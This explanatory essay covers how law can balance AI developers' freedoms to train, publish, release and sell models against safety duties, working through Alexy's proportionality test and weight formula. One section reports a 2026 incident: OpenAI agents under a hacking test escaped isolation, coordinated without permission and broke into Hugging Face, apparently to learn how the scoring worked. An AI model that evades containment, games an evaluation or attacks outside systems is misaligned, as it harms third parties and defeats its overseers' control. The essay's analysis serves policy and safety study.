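# Balancing AI developers' freedoms against safety obligations

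## Developers' freedoms and safety duties

Balancing AI developers' freedoms against safety obligations means deciding how far governments, courts and companies' own rules should restrict the building and use of AI models to prevent harm. Developers want to train and study models, publish their findings, and release or sell the models. Legislators and regulators place duties on them, from posting a safety plan on a website to switching a model off, and some developers take on duties voluntarily. Every duty burdens someone, often users and outside researchers who had no say in how the developer behaved.

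### Models, weights and releases

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code, because it has learned patterns from very large amounts of data. These patterns are stored in its weights, an enormous list of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means altering it through further training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. California's statute SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a more precise threshold based on computing power and covers models that took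 more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People loosely call such models open source, though the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

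### Five freedoms

"The freedom to develop AI" usually covers at least five freedoms: to train a model, to do research and publish it, to release weights, to sell access, and to keep a deployed model running. A law can end one of these without affecting the others, so each needs to be valued separately.

A developer barred from training models has none of its own to study or sell. Users get nothing from a model still in training. The public might benefit from the finished model, and California's legislators named medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as possible areas in the opening findings of SB 53. Nobody can quantify such benefits before the model exists, so it is unusually hard to estimate what would be lost under a ban on training.

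The freedom to research covers experiments inside the company, including tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, and the freedom to publish covers sharing the results. Developers gain reputation and recruits by publishing, and users learn where a model fails. The public probably gains most, since outsiders can check a company's safety claims only if they know how the company arrived at them. Publishing is also risky, because attackers can use a paper on how a safeguard fails to find its weak points.

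A developer that releases weights gives up much of its control over who pays for the model and benefits mostly indirectly, from programmers who build on its work. The benefits to users are clearer. A firm can run the model on its own premises and keep sensitive data there, and a small team can adapt it to a language that the big companies neglect. Researchers can look inside the model, which some safety work requires and a paid interface does not allow. More competitors can also enter the market. Tse and colleagues wrote their list of benefits for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open models and so has a stake in the question. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same list and says the benefits may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. That condition is in doubt for frontier models. *The 2026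 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that the risks of a release cross borders, so a government that permits one is making a decision that affects other countries.

Selling access to a model funds the next one and lets people use a model that most of them could not afford to run. It also benefits the public, because a seller who hosts the model keeps control of it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit it, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

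Shutting down a deployed model is more disruptive than banning sales to new customers, because it immediately breaks things that already work, such as a firm's customer service or a hospital's note-taking. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this continuity problem for businesses. The public has an interest both in stopping a dangerous model and in keeping it running, because services it relies on may run on that model.

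### The ladder of duties

Safety duties, roughly from lightest to heaviest, are disclosing, testing, reporting incidents, submitting to audits, keeping a shutdown capability, pausing, and shutting down when ordered.

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, though it may black out trade secrets. It must also report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Testing is a greater burden on developers when the government does it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal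 that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market.

An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation follows applicable standards and policies. Independent audits have proved hard to get into law. California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A shutdown capability is a developer's technical ability to slow, restrict or switch off a model it runs. A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to use that ability. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Ted Lieu's office, would provide for both. A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release,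 which companies sometimes choose themselves.

The order is only rough, since a government test that delays a launch by six months can easily cost more than a two-week pause.

Suppose a company is training a model called Alder and plans to sell access in the spring and release the weights a year later. A disclosure duty leaves all five freedoms intact, though it makes the company reveal information it might have kept private. A compulsory test before launch delays the sale and the release of weights but does not affect training. Incident reports and audits both take staff time, and an auditor who is allowed to read unpublished experiments also intrudes on the freedom to research.

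The effect of a duty to keep a shutdown capability depends on who holds the model's weights. While Alder runs only on the company's own servers, the duty is an engineering expense. Once other people have the weights, the company cannot switch off their copies, so a law that applied the duty to every copy would forbid the planned release even if it did not mention releases. A pause in training restricts the freedom to train, and Alder's customers may not notice it. If the pause extends to internal use, it also stops research, including research into Alder's flaws. A shutdown order affects customers immediately, but the company can keep training Alder's successor unless the order covers that too.

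### Liberties, rights and who holds them

In a country with no law about training AI models, a company has a bare liberty to train one, meaning only that nobody forbids it. Legislators can end that liberty by passing an ordinary statute, and usually need to give little more than a sensible reason. If the freedom is a protected right, the state must justify restricting it, and a court may strike down the restriction if the justification fails. Courts in many countries assess the justification with the proportionality test, under which a measure must, in essence, serve its aim and do no more harm than the aim is worth. Any measure that restricts a protected freedom is called an interference, whether or not it is justified.

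Developers and their critics often misunderstand each other over the difference between a liberty and a right. Developers may be correct that they have always been free to do something, but this establishes only a liberty. To establish a right, a developer must cite a constitution, treaty or statute that protects the activity. There is an obvious case for protecting a researcher's paper as speech. The case is weaker for a training run, and selling access looks mostly like ordinary business, which governments routinely regulate.

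It also matters whose freedom is restricted. A scientist barred from publishing a finding suffers a personal loss, because she has less say in what she thinks and tells others. A company has no conscience, so the case for its freedom rests on the interests of its owners, its employees and, above all, its customers. Legal systems grant companies some rights, including property and speech, so a court cannot simply dismiss a company's claim, but it can ask which people the restriction would hurt and how badly.

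Nearly all frontier developers are companies, because hardly anyone else can afford the training. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the richest of them, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms behind the frontier. A rule against open-weight releases is harder to classify. It formally binds companies, but it also takes research material away from academics who study the insides of models, and they are individuals with claims of their own.

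### Why the conflict is practical now

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. The department lifted the controls later that month, so the suspension lasted a few weeks at most.

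The following month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, inside a computer system meant to be sealed off and with some of the usual safeguards turned down. The models ran as many agents, separate copies that act over many steps with little supervision. Some of the agents got round the isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and that about 700 of those joined the attack. No human had directed it. The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) said they were looking for the solutions, while the investigators thought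 they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI then locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed some training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot".

The investigators' figures are estimates. The investigators spent six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information. Still, the two accounts agree on the main facts, and OpenAI had little reason to make itself look worse.

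The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so duties that begin at release would not have covered it. SB 53 requires a transparency report on deployment, and the Hawley and Blumenthal test would come before a model reaches the market. One SB 53 provision covers internal use, requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. It is doubtful that a break-in like this counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" under the statute's wording. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

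Leaving the matter to the company also has problems. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's own technical report. The Decoder reported that METR had also documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though OpenAI said in late July that it had found no other incident of its own on this scale. The affair also gives defenders of open models some support, because Hugging Face had begun to reconstruct the attack with open models before OpenAI's staff got in touch.

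### Catastrophic risk: misuse and loss of control

The break-in did limited damage, but the hardest disputes concern catastrophic risk, a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of society or human extinction. California's SB 53 uses the same term for a much smaller harm, defining it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. One airliner crash can exceed that threshold. Because societies have long experience with accidents of that size but none with extinction, an argument that works at SB 53's threshold may not apply to catastrophes on the larger scale.

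Such harm could come from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon. It could also come from loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The July incident does not meet this definition, since OpenAI could still stop its agents and did. But it makes the earlier judgement look less secure, because the agents evaded their restrictions and worked together for days before OpenAI understood what was happening.

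Misuse requires a person with access to a model, so measures against it affect how developers sell models and release weights. Loss of control can begin inside the laboratory without any customer involved, so measures against it affect training and internal research. Vetting customers would not have helped with OpenAI's agents in July, and a shutdown capability on a company's own servers cannot stop a criminal who runs a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open models because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

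## How balancing works: the proportionality test and the weight formula

Suppose the company training Alder, the imaginary model from the previous section, challenges one of these duties in a country that protects the affected freedom as a right. The judges must decide whether the duty's benefits justify restricting that freedom, using a method that other people can check. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (1945–2026) developed a detailed method, largely from the judgments of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

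### Rules and principles

Alexy divided legal norms into rules and principles. A rule demands something definite, and people either follow it or break it. California's duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days is a rule, so a developer that reports on day 16 has broken it. To apply a rule, a judge checks whether the facts fit its conditions, a step lawyers call subsumption. In an example from *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003), murder carries life imprisonment, treacherous killing is murder, and killing a defenceless sleeper is treacherous, so a person who did that goes to prison for life.

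In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy calls principles "optimization requirements" because people must fulfil them as far as the facts and competing principles allow. On this view, freedom of research and the protection of life are both principles. Neither alone settles whether a government may stop a training run, so a judge has to weigh them against each other.

Germany's Constitutional Court adopted this approach in 1958 in the Lüth case, which *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) treats as the starting point. Lüth had called for a boycott of films by Veit Harlan, the most prominent director of the Nazi period. A Hamburg court ordered him to stop because it thought the call violated a civil-code provision on public policy. If constitutional rights were only rules, the judges would have had to decide only whether the call was speech and whether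 the provision applied. The Constitutional Court held that they also had to weigh free expression against the interests behind the provision, and Lüth won.

Some theorists reject the division between rules and principles. Giovanni Battista Ratti argues that nobody can tell the two apart, and Alexy (2023) responds to him in *Giovanni Battista Ratti's Critique of Principles Theory*. Courts can use the proportionality test without settling this dispute, and EU law requires regulators to act proportionately whichever theory is right.

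### The proportionality test

A court first asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, such as preventing deaths. Shielding an established developer from competition presumably would not qualify. Alexy's own list omits this step and contains only the three that follow.

Suitability means that the measure must advance its aim at least a little. German legislators once required applicants for a falconry licence to pass a shooting exam. Alexy recounts that the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement because shooting skills did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. Few laws fail so badly, but a duty on AI developers to vet customers might be unsuitable if its only stated aim were to stop agents escaping from internal tests.

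Necessity means that no milder measure would work equally well. Germany had banned puffed-rice sweets, such as Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court said a label would protect shoppers just as effectively, so the ban was unlawful. Similarly, a ban on releasing a model would fail if a compulsory test caught the same dangers. In practice, a government can often reply that the milder measure works slightly less well, in which case the necessity test does not settle the matter.

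The necessity test also doesn't settle the matter if the milder measure harms a third interest. Making Alder's developer hand every customer conversation to a regulator might burden the company less than a ban on sales, but it would badly damage the customers' privacy. Suitability and necessity only rule out useless or needlessly harsh measures, and dropping those helps one side without harming the other. The court must balance when every remaining option would harm someone's interests.

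Balancing, which Alexy calls proportionality in the narrow sense, follows two laws. The first is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. To judge that importance, a court asks how badly the other principle would suffer if the state did nothing. The court therefore compares a real interference, what the restriction does to the developer, with a hypothetical one, what its absence would do to the people it protects. Alexy calls a restriction disproportionate if the real interference is more severe.

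Under the second law, the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain its factual premises must be. For example, a government needs better evidence to close a laboratory than to demand a report from it.

### The weight formula

Alexy combined the two laws in a fraction:

W = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The small i marks the freedom that the measure restricts, and the small j marks the competing principle that it serves.

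| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Iᵢ | How severely the measure interferes with the freedom | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Iⱼ | How severely the competing principle would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Wᵢ, Wⱼ | Abstract weight: how important each principle is before anyone looks at the facts | The same three grades |
| Rᵢ, Rⱼ | Reliability: how well supported the factual assumptions on each side are | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |
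| W | The weight of the freedom in this particular case | Above, below or equal to 1 |

If W is above 1, the freedom prevails and the measure is unconstitutional. If W is below 1, the restriction prevails. If W is exactly 1, the sides tie, and the legislature may decide whether to impose the measure. Alexy relied on these ties to answer critics who feared that his theory would turn every political question into a constitutional one.

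Many constitutional principles have the same abstract weight, so Wᵢ and Wⱼ cancel out. But the right to life outranks the general freedom to do as one likes, and some people would also rank a scientist's freedom to publish above a firm's freedom to trade.

The grades double because, in Alexy's view, a right gains force at an increasing rate as the interference with it gets worse. Alexy illustrates this with a finer scale of nine grades running from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, the gravest interference for the most trivial reason, scores 256. If the grades were instead numbered 1 to 9 and subtracted, the same case would score only 8. Alexy thought nine grades were about the limit, because nobody can argue over whether an interference is "seriously slightly moderate".

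### Tobacco, satire and cannabis

German tobacco producers had to print health warnings on their products. The Constitutional Court considered this a minor interference with their freedom to pursue their occupation, whereas a total ban on tobacco would have been a serious one. The health risks of smoking were great. With the other values equal on both sides, W is 1/4, and the court called the outcome "obvious".

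Tobacco is an easy case because it concerns business costs and measurable illness. Alexy therefore adds a case about speech. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court in Düsseldorf awarded him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court rated the damages a serious interference with free expression, since they could deter the magazine from publishing as it had before. It rated "born Murderer" at most a moderate attack on the officer, because it belonged to a running joke in which the Federal President was a "born Citizen". That makes W at least 4/2, or 2, so damages for this insult violated the magazine's rights. "Cripple" was a serious attack because it humiliated him, so W is 4/4, or 1, and the damages stood.

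In the cannabis case the court had to decide whether legislators could make cannabis a matter for the criminal law. They assumed that prohibition was necessary to avert dangers to public health, and the court found this assumption uncertain but "maintainable", which is Alexy's middle grade of reliability. So Rⱼ is 1/2. The prohibition certainly restricted people's liberty, so Rᵢ is 1. The harm to health without it can be at most serious, so Iⱼ is no more than 4. The court upheld the prohibition, so W cannot exceed 1:

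W = (Iᵢ × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = Iᵢ / 2 ≤ 1

Iᵢ is therefore at most 2, and Alexy concludes that the court must have regarded the interference as no worse than moderate, although it never said so.

This calculation starts from the verdict and solves for a missing value, so it cannot show that the verdict was right. Someone who thinks criminal punishment for using a drug is a serious interference will put in 4, get 2, and conclude either that the judges were wrong or that the formula leaves something out.

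### Two duties on AI developers

Every value in the next two calculations is an assumption, chosen to show how the method works. No court has assigned any of them.

The first example is a duty to report dangerous incidents to a public authority. We assume that this duty interferes only lightly with the company's freedom to run its business, since it takes staff time and reduces secrecy somewhat (Iᵢ = 1), that this burden is certain (Rᵢ = 1), and that the abstract weights are equal. If the authorities learned of dangerous failures late or never, the harm could be serious (Iⱼ = 4). Reports plausibly help prevent such harm, though this is unproven (Rⱼ = 1/2).

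W = (1 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/2) = 1/2

The duty stands even on the weakest evidence in the scale, because W then rises only to 1 and the legislature may still impose the duty. It fails only if the harm is also less than serious. For example, a moderate harm on the weakest evidence gives W = 2.

An indefinite ban on training frontier models must first pass the earlier steps of the test. Necessity is a real obstacle, because the developer will say that compulsory tests or a pause with an end date would protect people equally well. This example assumes that they would not, and again assumes a serious harm on plausible evidence. The ban's interference with the developer's freedom is serious (Iᵢ = 4) and certain (Rᵢ = 1).

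W = (4 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 1 × 1/2) = 2

The freedom prevails, so the ban fails the test. If the evidence were reliable, W would be 1 and the legislature could choose. With these assumptions W cannot be lower than 1, because "serious" is the highest grade for both the harm and the ban. Yet it is far from obvious that human extinction belongs in the same grade as a large industrial accident. A pause of a few months might count as a moderate interference, which would make W 2/2, or 1, and leave the decision to the legislature.

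The verdict in the second case depends mostly on two assumptions: how reliable the evidence is and whose loss counts. Two judges who agree about everything else will reach different verdicts if one finds the danger plausible and the other finds it well established. As for whose loss counts, the company is certain to lose its freedom to train, but the public's loss is uncertain because it depends on models that do not exist yet. A judge who puts the public's loss on the left side of the dispute should therefore lower Rᵢ to 1/2, which makes W equal 1 and the ban permissible. Developers who defend their freedom by pointing to future cures may weaken their case under this method, unless the cures are important enough to raise the grade of the interference or its abstract weight.

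### Proportionality in EU rules on AI

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues applied a version of the formula to the EU's AI Act. The act sorts AI systems into four risk categories (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), mostly by purpose, and attaches heavier duties to the riskier ones. Novelli and colleagues think that broad areas of use are too crude a guide and would test whether a category fits a concrete scenario. Their example is software that classifies people by biometric traits. They put the damage that the category's restrictions do to public safety, which such software may serve, in the numerator, and the importance of protecting privacy in that scenario in the denominator.

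They changed the method in three ways. Their scale is 1, 2, 4 and 16, though their worked examples also use 8. They left out reliability to keep the explanation simple. They also suggest that any result from 1 to 4 is acceptable, and that a result outside that range is a reason to move the system to another category.

The third change is the largest. For Alexy, a measure that scores 2 is unconstitutional, while Novelli and colleagues would accept it. Germany's tobacco warnings, which score 1/4, would fall outside their range, presumably as too soft. Their range makes more sense given its background in a British safety principle, under which firms must keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Costs can therefore somewhat exceed benefits. A regulator using the range would also look for rules that protect too little, whereas a court hearing a developer's complaint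 normally looks only for rules that restrict too much.

Leaving out reliability is harder to defend for frontier models. In the training ban above, the two sides differed only because one had weaker evidence, so ignoring reliability lowers the score from 2 to 1. Two members of the team later helped write *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't use scores. It proposes settling typical conflicts between rights in general terms, a technique known as definitional balancing, and letting new facts overturn the conclusion. Allowing for new facts matters because definitional balancing alone can force a judge to apply a general answer to a case it does not fit.

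Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law limits how much testing can be demanded, because such requirements must be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) go through the proportionality test step by step in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a Policy Forum article in the journal *Science*. Both lead authors work at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the act, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

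They consider an evaluation suitable if it yields enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to the specific danger, and meet scientific standards of measurement. A regulator learns very little from a test that every model passes. An evaluation is necessary if no other is both less burdensome and at least as informative, where burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the provider's systems. The last step is to judge whether the burden clearly outweighs the information, given how risky the model seems and how large the provider is.

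Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model which code segments contain the flaws. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails it is unlikely to succeed in reality, but a pass proves little.
- BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but somebody has to set up and coordinate several systems.
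- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the firmest statistics. It also appears to cost the most.

All three tests pass the necessity step, because each can provide some level of information that the others can't provide more cheaply. The regulator therefore still has to choose between a cheap, weak test and an expensive, strong one. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to stronger ones if the results are unclear or worrying. For the newest models, the first stage may now be close to a formality, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

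That break-in happened while the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so a demanding evaluation can endanger outsiders. Their account omits this risk and counts only burdens on the provider and its users. In Alexy's terms, the safety of outsiders is a third interest, so a regulator cannot choose between tests by comparing only how informative they are and how much they burden the provider.

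Mougan and colleagues do not use the weight formula or offer another way to calculate the final step. They call this step, weighing information against burden, an open challenge that needs both research and a normative judgment. For now, an EU regulator can use proportionality to rule out pointless or wasteful tests but has no agreed method for deciding how much testing is enough. EU courts do, however, leave regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments.

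### Is there a rational standard?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that balancing had no rational standard. He wrote that judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies". The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink held that balancing ultimately depends on "subjective and decisionistic evaluations", meaning that the judge simply decides.

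Alexy replied that the judges in the *Titanic* case gave reasons that anyone can examine: damages could deter the magazine, and the word "cripple" humiliates a disabled man. The verdict then follows from the grades, so a critic can refute it by showing that a grade is wrong. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but a weaker one to the worry that two careful judges may reach opposite results. Alexy conceded that people can dispute the grade given to "born Murderer", and a judge who had rated that insult serious would have let the damages stand.

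Alexy never claimed that balancing yields one right answer every time. Borowski's defence of balancing, *On Apples and Oranges*, distinguishes the views that it never, always or sometimes gives a rational answer. He finds the last by far the most plausible and says that most people in the field hold it. The tobacco warnings and the reporting duty are good evidence for this moderate view. But AI developers and their critics disagree mostly about heavier measures supported by weaker evidence, where the moderate view offers much less assurance that balancing will give a rational answer.

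Alexy cites how German judges reason as evidence for his theory, but *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that the theory describes how they review legislation. The *Titanic* case concerned a lower court's award of damages rather than legislation. Most duties on AI developers come from statutes, so his theory may be least accurate for the part of German practice most relevant to them.

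Habermas also argued that if judges can trade rights against policy goals, the "fire wall" that protects rights comes down. Alexy answered that a right gains strength faster and faster as the interference gets worse, so the gravest interferences are almost impossible to justify. On the scale, this is true when the reasons for interfering are weak, as in the cigar stub example. It is not true when the reasons are strong, because the same doubling applies to the other side of the fraction, so a serious interference only ties with a well-established serious danger. Governments that restrict AI development will nearly always cite a grave danger, which is when developers would most want a fire wall.

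Other critics say that freedom and safety have no common measure. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy accepts that one cannot compare an insult directly with a sum of money, but he says judges compare how much each matters under the constitution. Borowski adds that judges need only rank the two sides, since how far one outweighs the other makes no difference to the verdict.

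Alexy's answer to the problem of comparison works reasonably well for courts, because judges who share a constitution can at least argue about what it values, even if its text never mentions AI. It does not cover a company deciding whether to pause, or two governments with different constitutions negotiating a joint limit on training, because they have no shared constitution to consult. They can still use the steps of the test as a checklist.

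### What the numbers mean

The German jurist Thomas Riehm objected to the formula's arithmetic. He argued that the scale is opaque, that the method violates the mathematical principles of commutativity and linearity, and that it turns balancing into mathematics. *Formale Überlegungen zu Thomas Riehms Kritik an der Gewichtsformel* (2014), a German article, checked the steps one by one and could not confirm his findings.

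Alexy defended the numbers as an illustration. Each one stands for a judgment, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", that someone has to justify by argument, including moral argument. He denied that anyone could measure the severity of an interference on a continuous scale, so a rating of 4 does not mean that an interference is four times as bad as one rated 1.

That defence answers the charge of false precision, but the constitutional scholar Niels Petersen, whose argument Borowski sets out, pointed out that if the grades are only a ranking, the choice of numbers is arbitrary yet can decide the case. Borowski replies that three grades are nearly as easy to justify as a ranking and still permit the arithmetic. The table shows that Petersen has a point once reliability enters the formula. It gives W for interferences of each grade, set against a serious harm on plausible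 evidence, with three ways of numbering the grades.

| Interference | Even steps (1, 2, 3) | Doubling (1, 2, 4) | Tripling (1, 3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as the reporting duty | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Moderate, such as a pause of a few months | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Serious, such as the indefinite training ban | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The verdict in the first and last rows is the same under every numbering. In the middle row, the pause is unconstitutional, optional, or clearly justified, depending on the numbering. Alexy's reason for doubling, that rights gain strength disproportionately, supports tripling just as well. His conclusion about cannabis also depends on the numbering, because with even steps the court could have upheld the prohibition only if it regarded criminal punishment as a light interference.

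Other critics want to repair the formula. Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, argues that the two laws of balancing only limit what a legislature may do and do not determine which principle it should prefer. He also objects that in a single fraction, a high value for one factor can offset a low value for another. Suppose a measure causes a moderate loss on the weakest evidence and brings a light but certain gain. The formula gives (2 × 1/4) / (1 × 1), or 1/2, so the measure stands even though the loss is greater than the gain. Duarte would first compare gains with losses, then test whether the evidence is certain enough for the losses only if the measure passes. His scale runs from 1 to 256. Silva Sampaio (2026), in *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, objects that such precise numbers bring back the whole problem of comparison, and would rather build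 the test on the ordinary concepts of practical reasoning.

A judge can probably use the formula most safely to find out which judgment the verdict depends on. For the training ban, the verdict depends on the evidence, because W stays above 1 for any value of "plausible" below 1, as long as both harms have the same grade. The developer's lawyer should therefore argue about how well supported the danger is, and the government's lawyer about whether the danger is no worse than the loss of the freedom to train.

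## Ways to protect a freedom more firmly

Under the weight formula, whether a freedom prevails depends on the grades a judge gives it in each case. Many people think speech and scientific inquiry deserve firmer protection. Lawyers and philosophers have four ways to provide it, and a single example shows how they differ.

Suppose a researcher discovers how to remove the safeguards from Alder, the imaginary model of the earlier sections, and finds that without them it is good at breaking into hospital computers. If she publishes her method, other developers can repair the same weakness, but criminals can exploit it before they do. The legislature bans publication of the method. She may still announce that the weakness exists and send the details privately to developers, so the interference is moderate (2). An attack on hospitals would be a serious harm (4), and it is plausible (1/2) that the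 ban would prevent one. If the abstract weights are equal, W is 2 / (4 × 1/2), or 1, which is a tie, so the legislature may keep the ban.

### Four devices

The simplest way is to give free expression a higher abstract weight than the competing principle. Borowski's *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that the formula needs a separate factor for abstract weight because a principle that suffers less in a particular case can still prevail if it matters more in general. If expression has an abstract weight of 4 and public safety stays at 2, W rises to 2 and the ban fails.

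A stricter standard of justification demands more of the government without changing the ranking. The court can, for instance, decide ties in favour of the freedom. Borowski notes that the usual definition of proportionality gives the government the benefit of the doubt, but that the structure of balancing does not require this. The court can also refuse to consider evidence weaker than a set threshold. In the ordinary formula, weak evidence only reduces an argument's weight, but Borowski mentions criminal law as a field where an all-or-nothing threshold may be more suitable.

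An untouchable core, or "essence", is a part of a right that no benefit can justify taking away. Czarnocki (2024), in *Between Rights, Interests, and Risk*, gives Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as an example of a clause that protects one. It is hard to say what the core contains, and if a judge defines it as whatever is left after balancing, it adds no protection. A reasonable candidate here is the freedom to tell the public that a model is dangerous. The ban on the researcher's method leaves that freedom intact, but a ban on her whole paper, including its conclusion, would destroy it.

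The last way to protect a freedom more firmly is to give it a priority that rules out some reasons for restricting it. The judge asks why the government wants to ban the paper and rejects certain reasons, however much good the ban would do. For example, the judge might reject the reason that the paper would lower the share price of a national AI company.

The table applies the first three devices to the ban on the method and to a harsher ban on the whole paper, which interferes seriously (4) with the researcher's freedom. Excluding reasons has no row because its result depends on the law's aim, not on the grades.

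| Device | Method banned, plausible evidence | Method banned, reliable evidence | Whole paper banned, reliable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Legislature may choose (W = 1) | Ban stands (W = 1/2) | Legislature may choose (W = 1) |
| Higher abstract weight for expression | Ban fails (W = 2) | Legislature may choose (W = 1) | Ban fails (W = 2) |
| Only reliable evidence counts | Ban fails | Ban stands (W = 1/2) | Legislature may choose (W = 1) |
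| Core: telling the public of the danger | Legislature may choose (W = 1) | Ban stands (W = 1/2) | Ban fails |

An evidence threshold protects the researcher only until the government proves the danger. Giving her freedom a higher abstract weight or a protected core can protect her paper even after that, so these methods are stronger but also riskier.

### Reasons that do not count

The best-known rule for excluding reasons comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) lists the liberties that deserve special protection: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law. Rawls gave these "absolute weight" against reasons of public good, meaning the total satisfaction of people's preferences, and against any ideal of human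 excellence that the state might want to promote. A government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. For example, it may not deny a group equal political liberties because the group would use them to block policies needed for economic growth, even if the people denied those liberties are the same people who would gain from the growth.

Rawls gave this priority only to a short list of basic liberties, not to liberty in general. For other liberties, he presumed only that the state needs a sufficient reason to restrict people. He wanted to keep the list short because every addition risks weakening the most essential liberties and bringing back the "indeterminate and unguided balancing problems" he hoped to avoid.

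Rawls also distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. A debate needs rules about who speaks when, and such rules are harmless as long as they leave the liberty's "central range of application" intact. Bans on arguing for a political doctrine or discussing facts that bear on whether society's basic institutions are just are restrictions. On this view, requiring the researcher to give developers 90 days to repair the weakness before she publishes looks like regulation. A permanent ban on publishing her method restricts content, though instructions for an attack are far from the political argument that Rawls mainly had in mind. Her finding that hospitals depend on an unsafe model is much closer to political argument.

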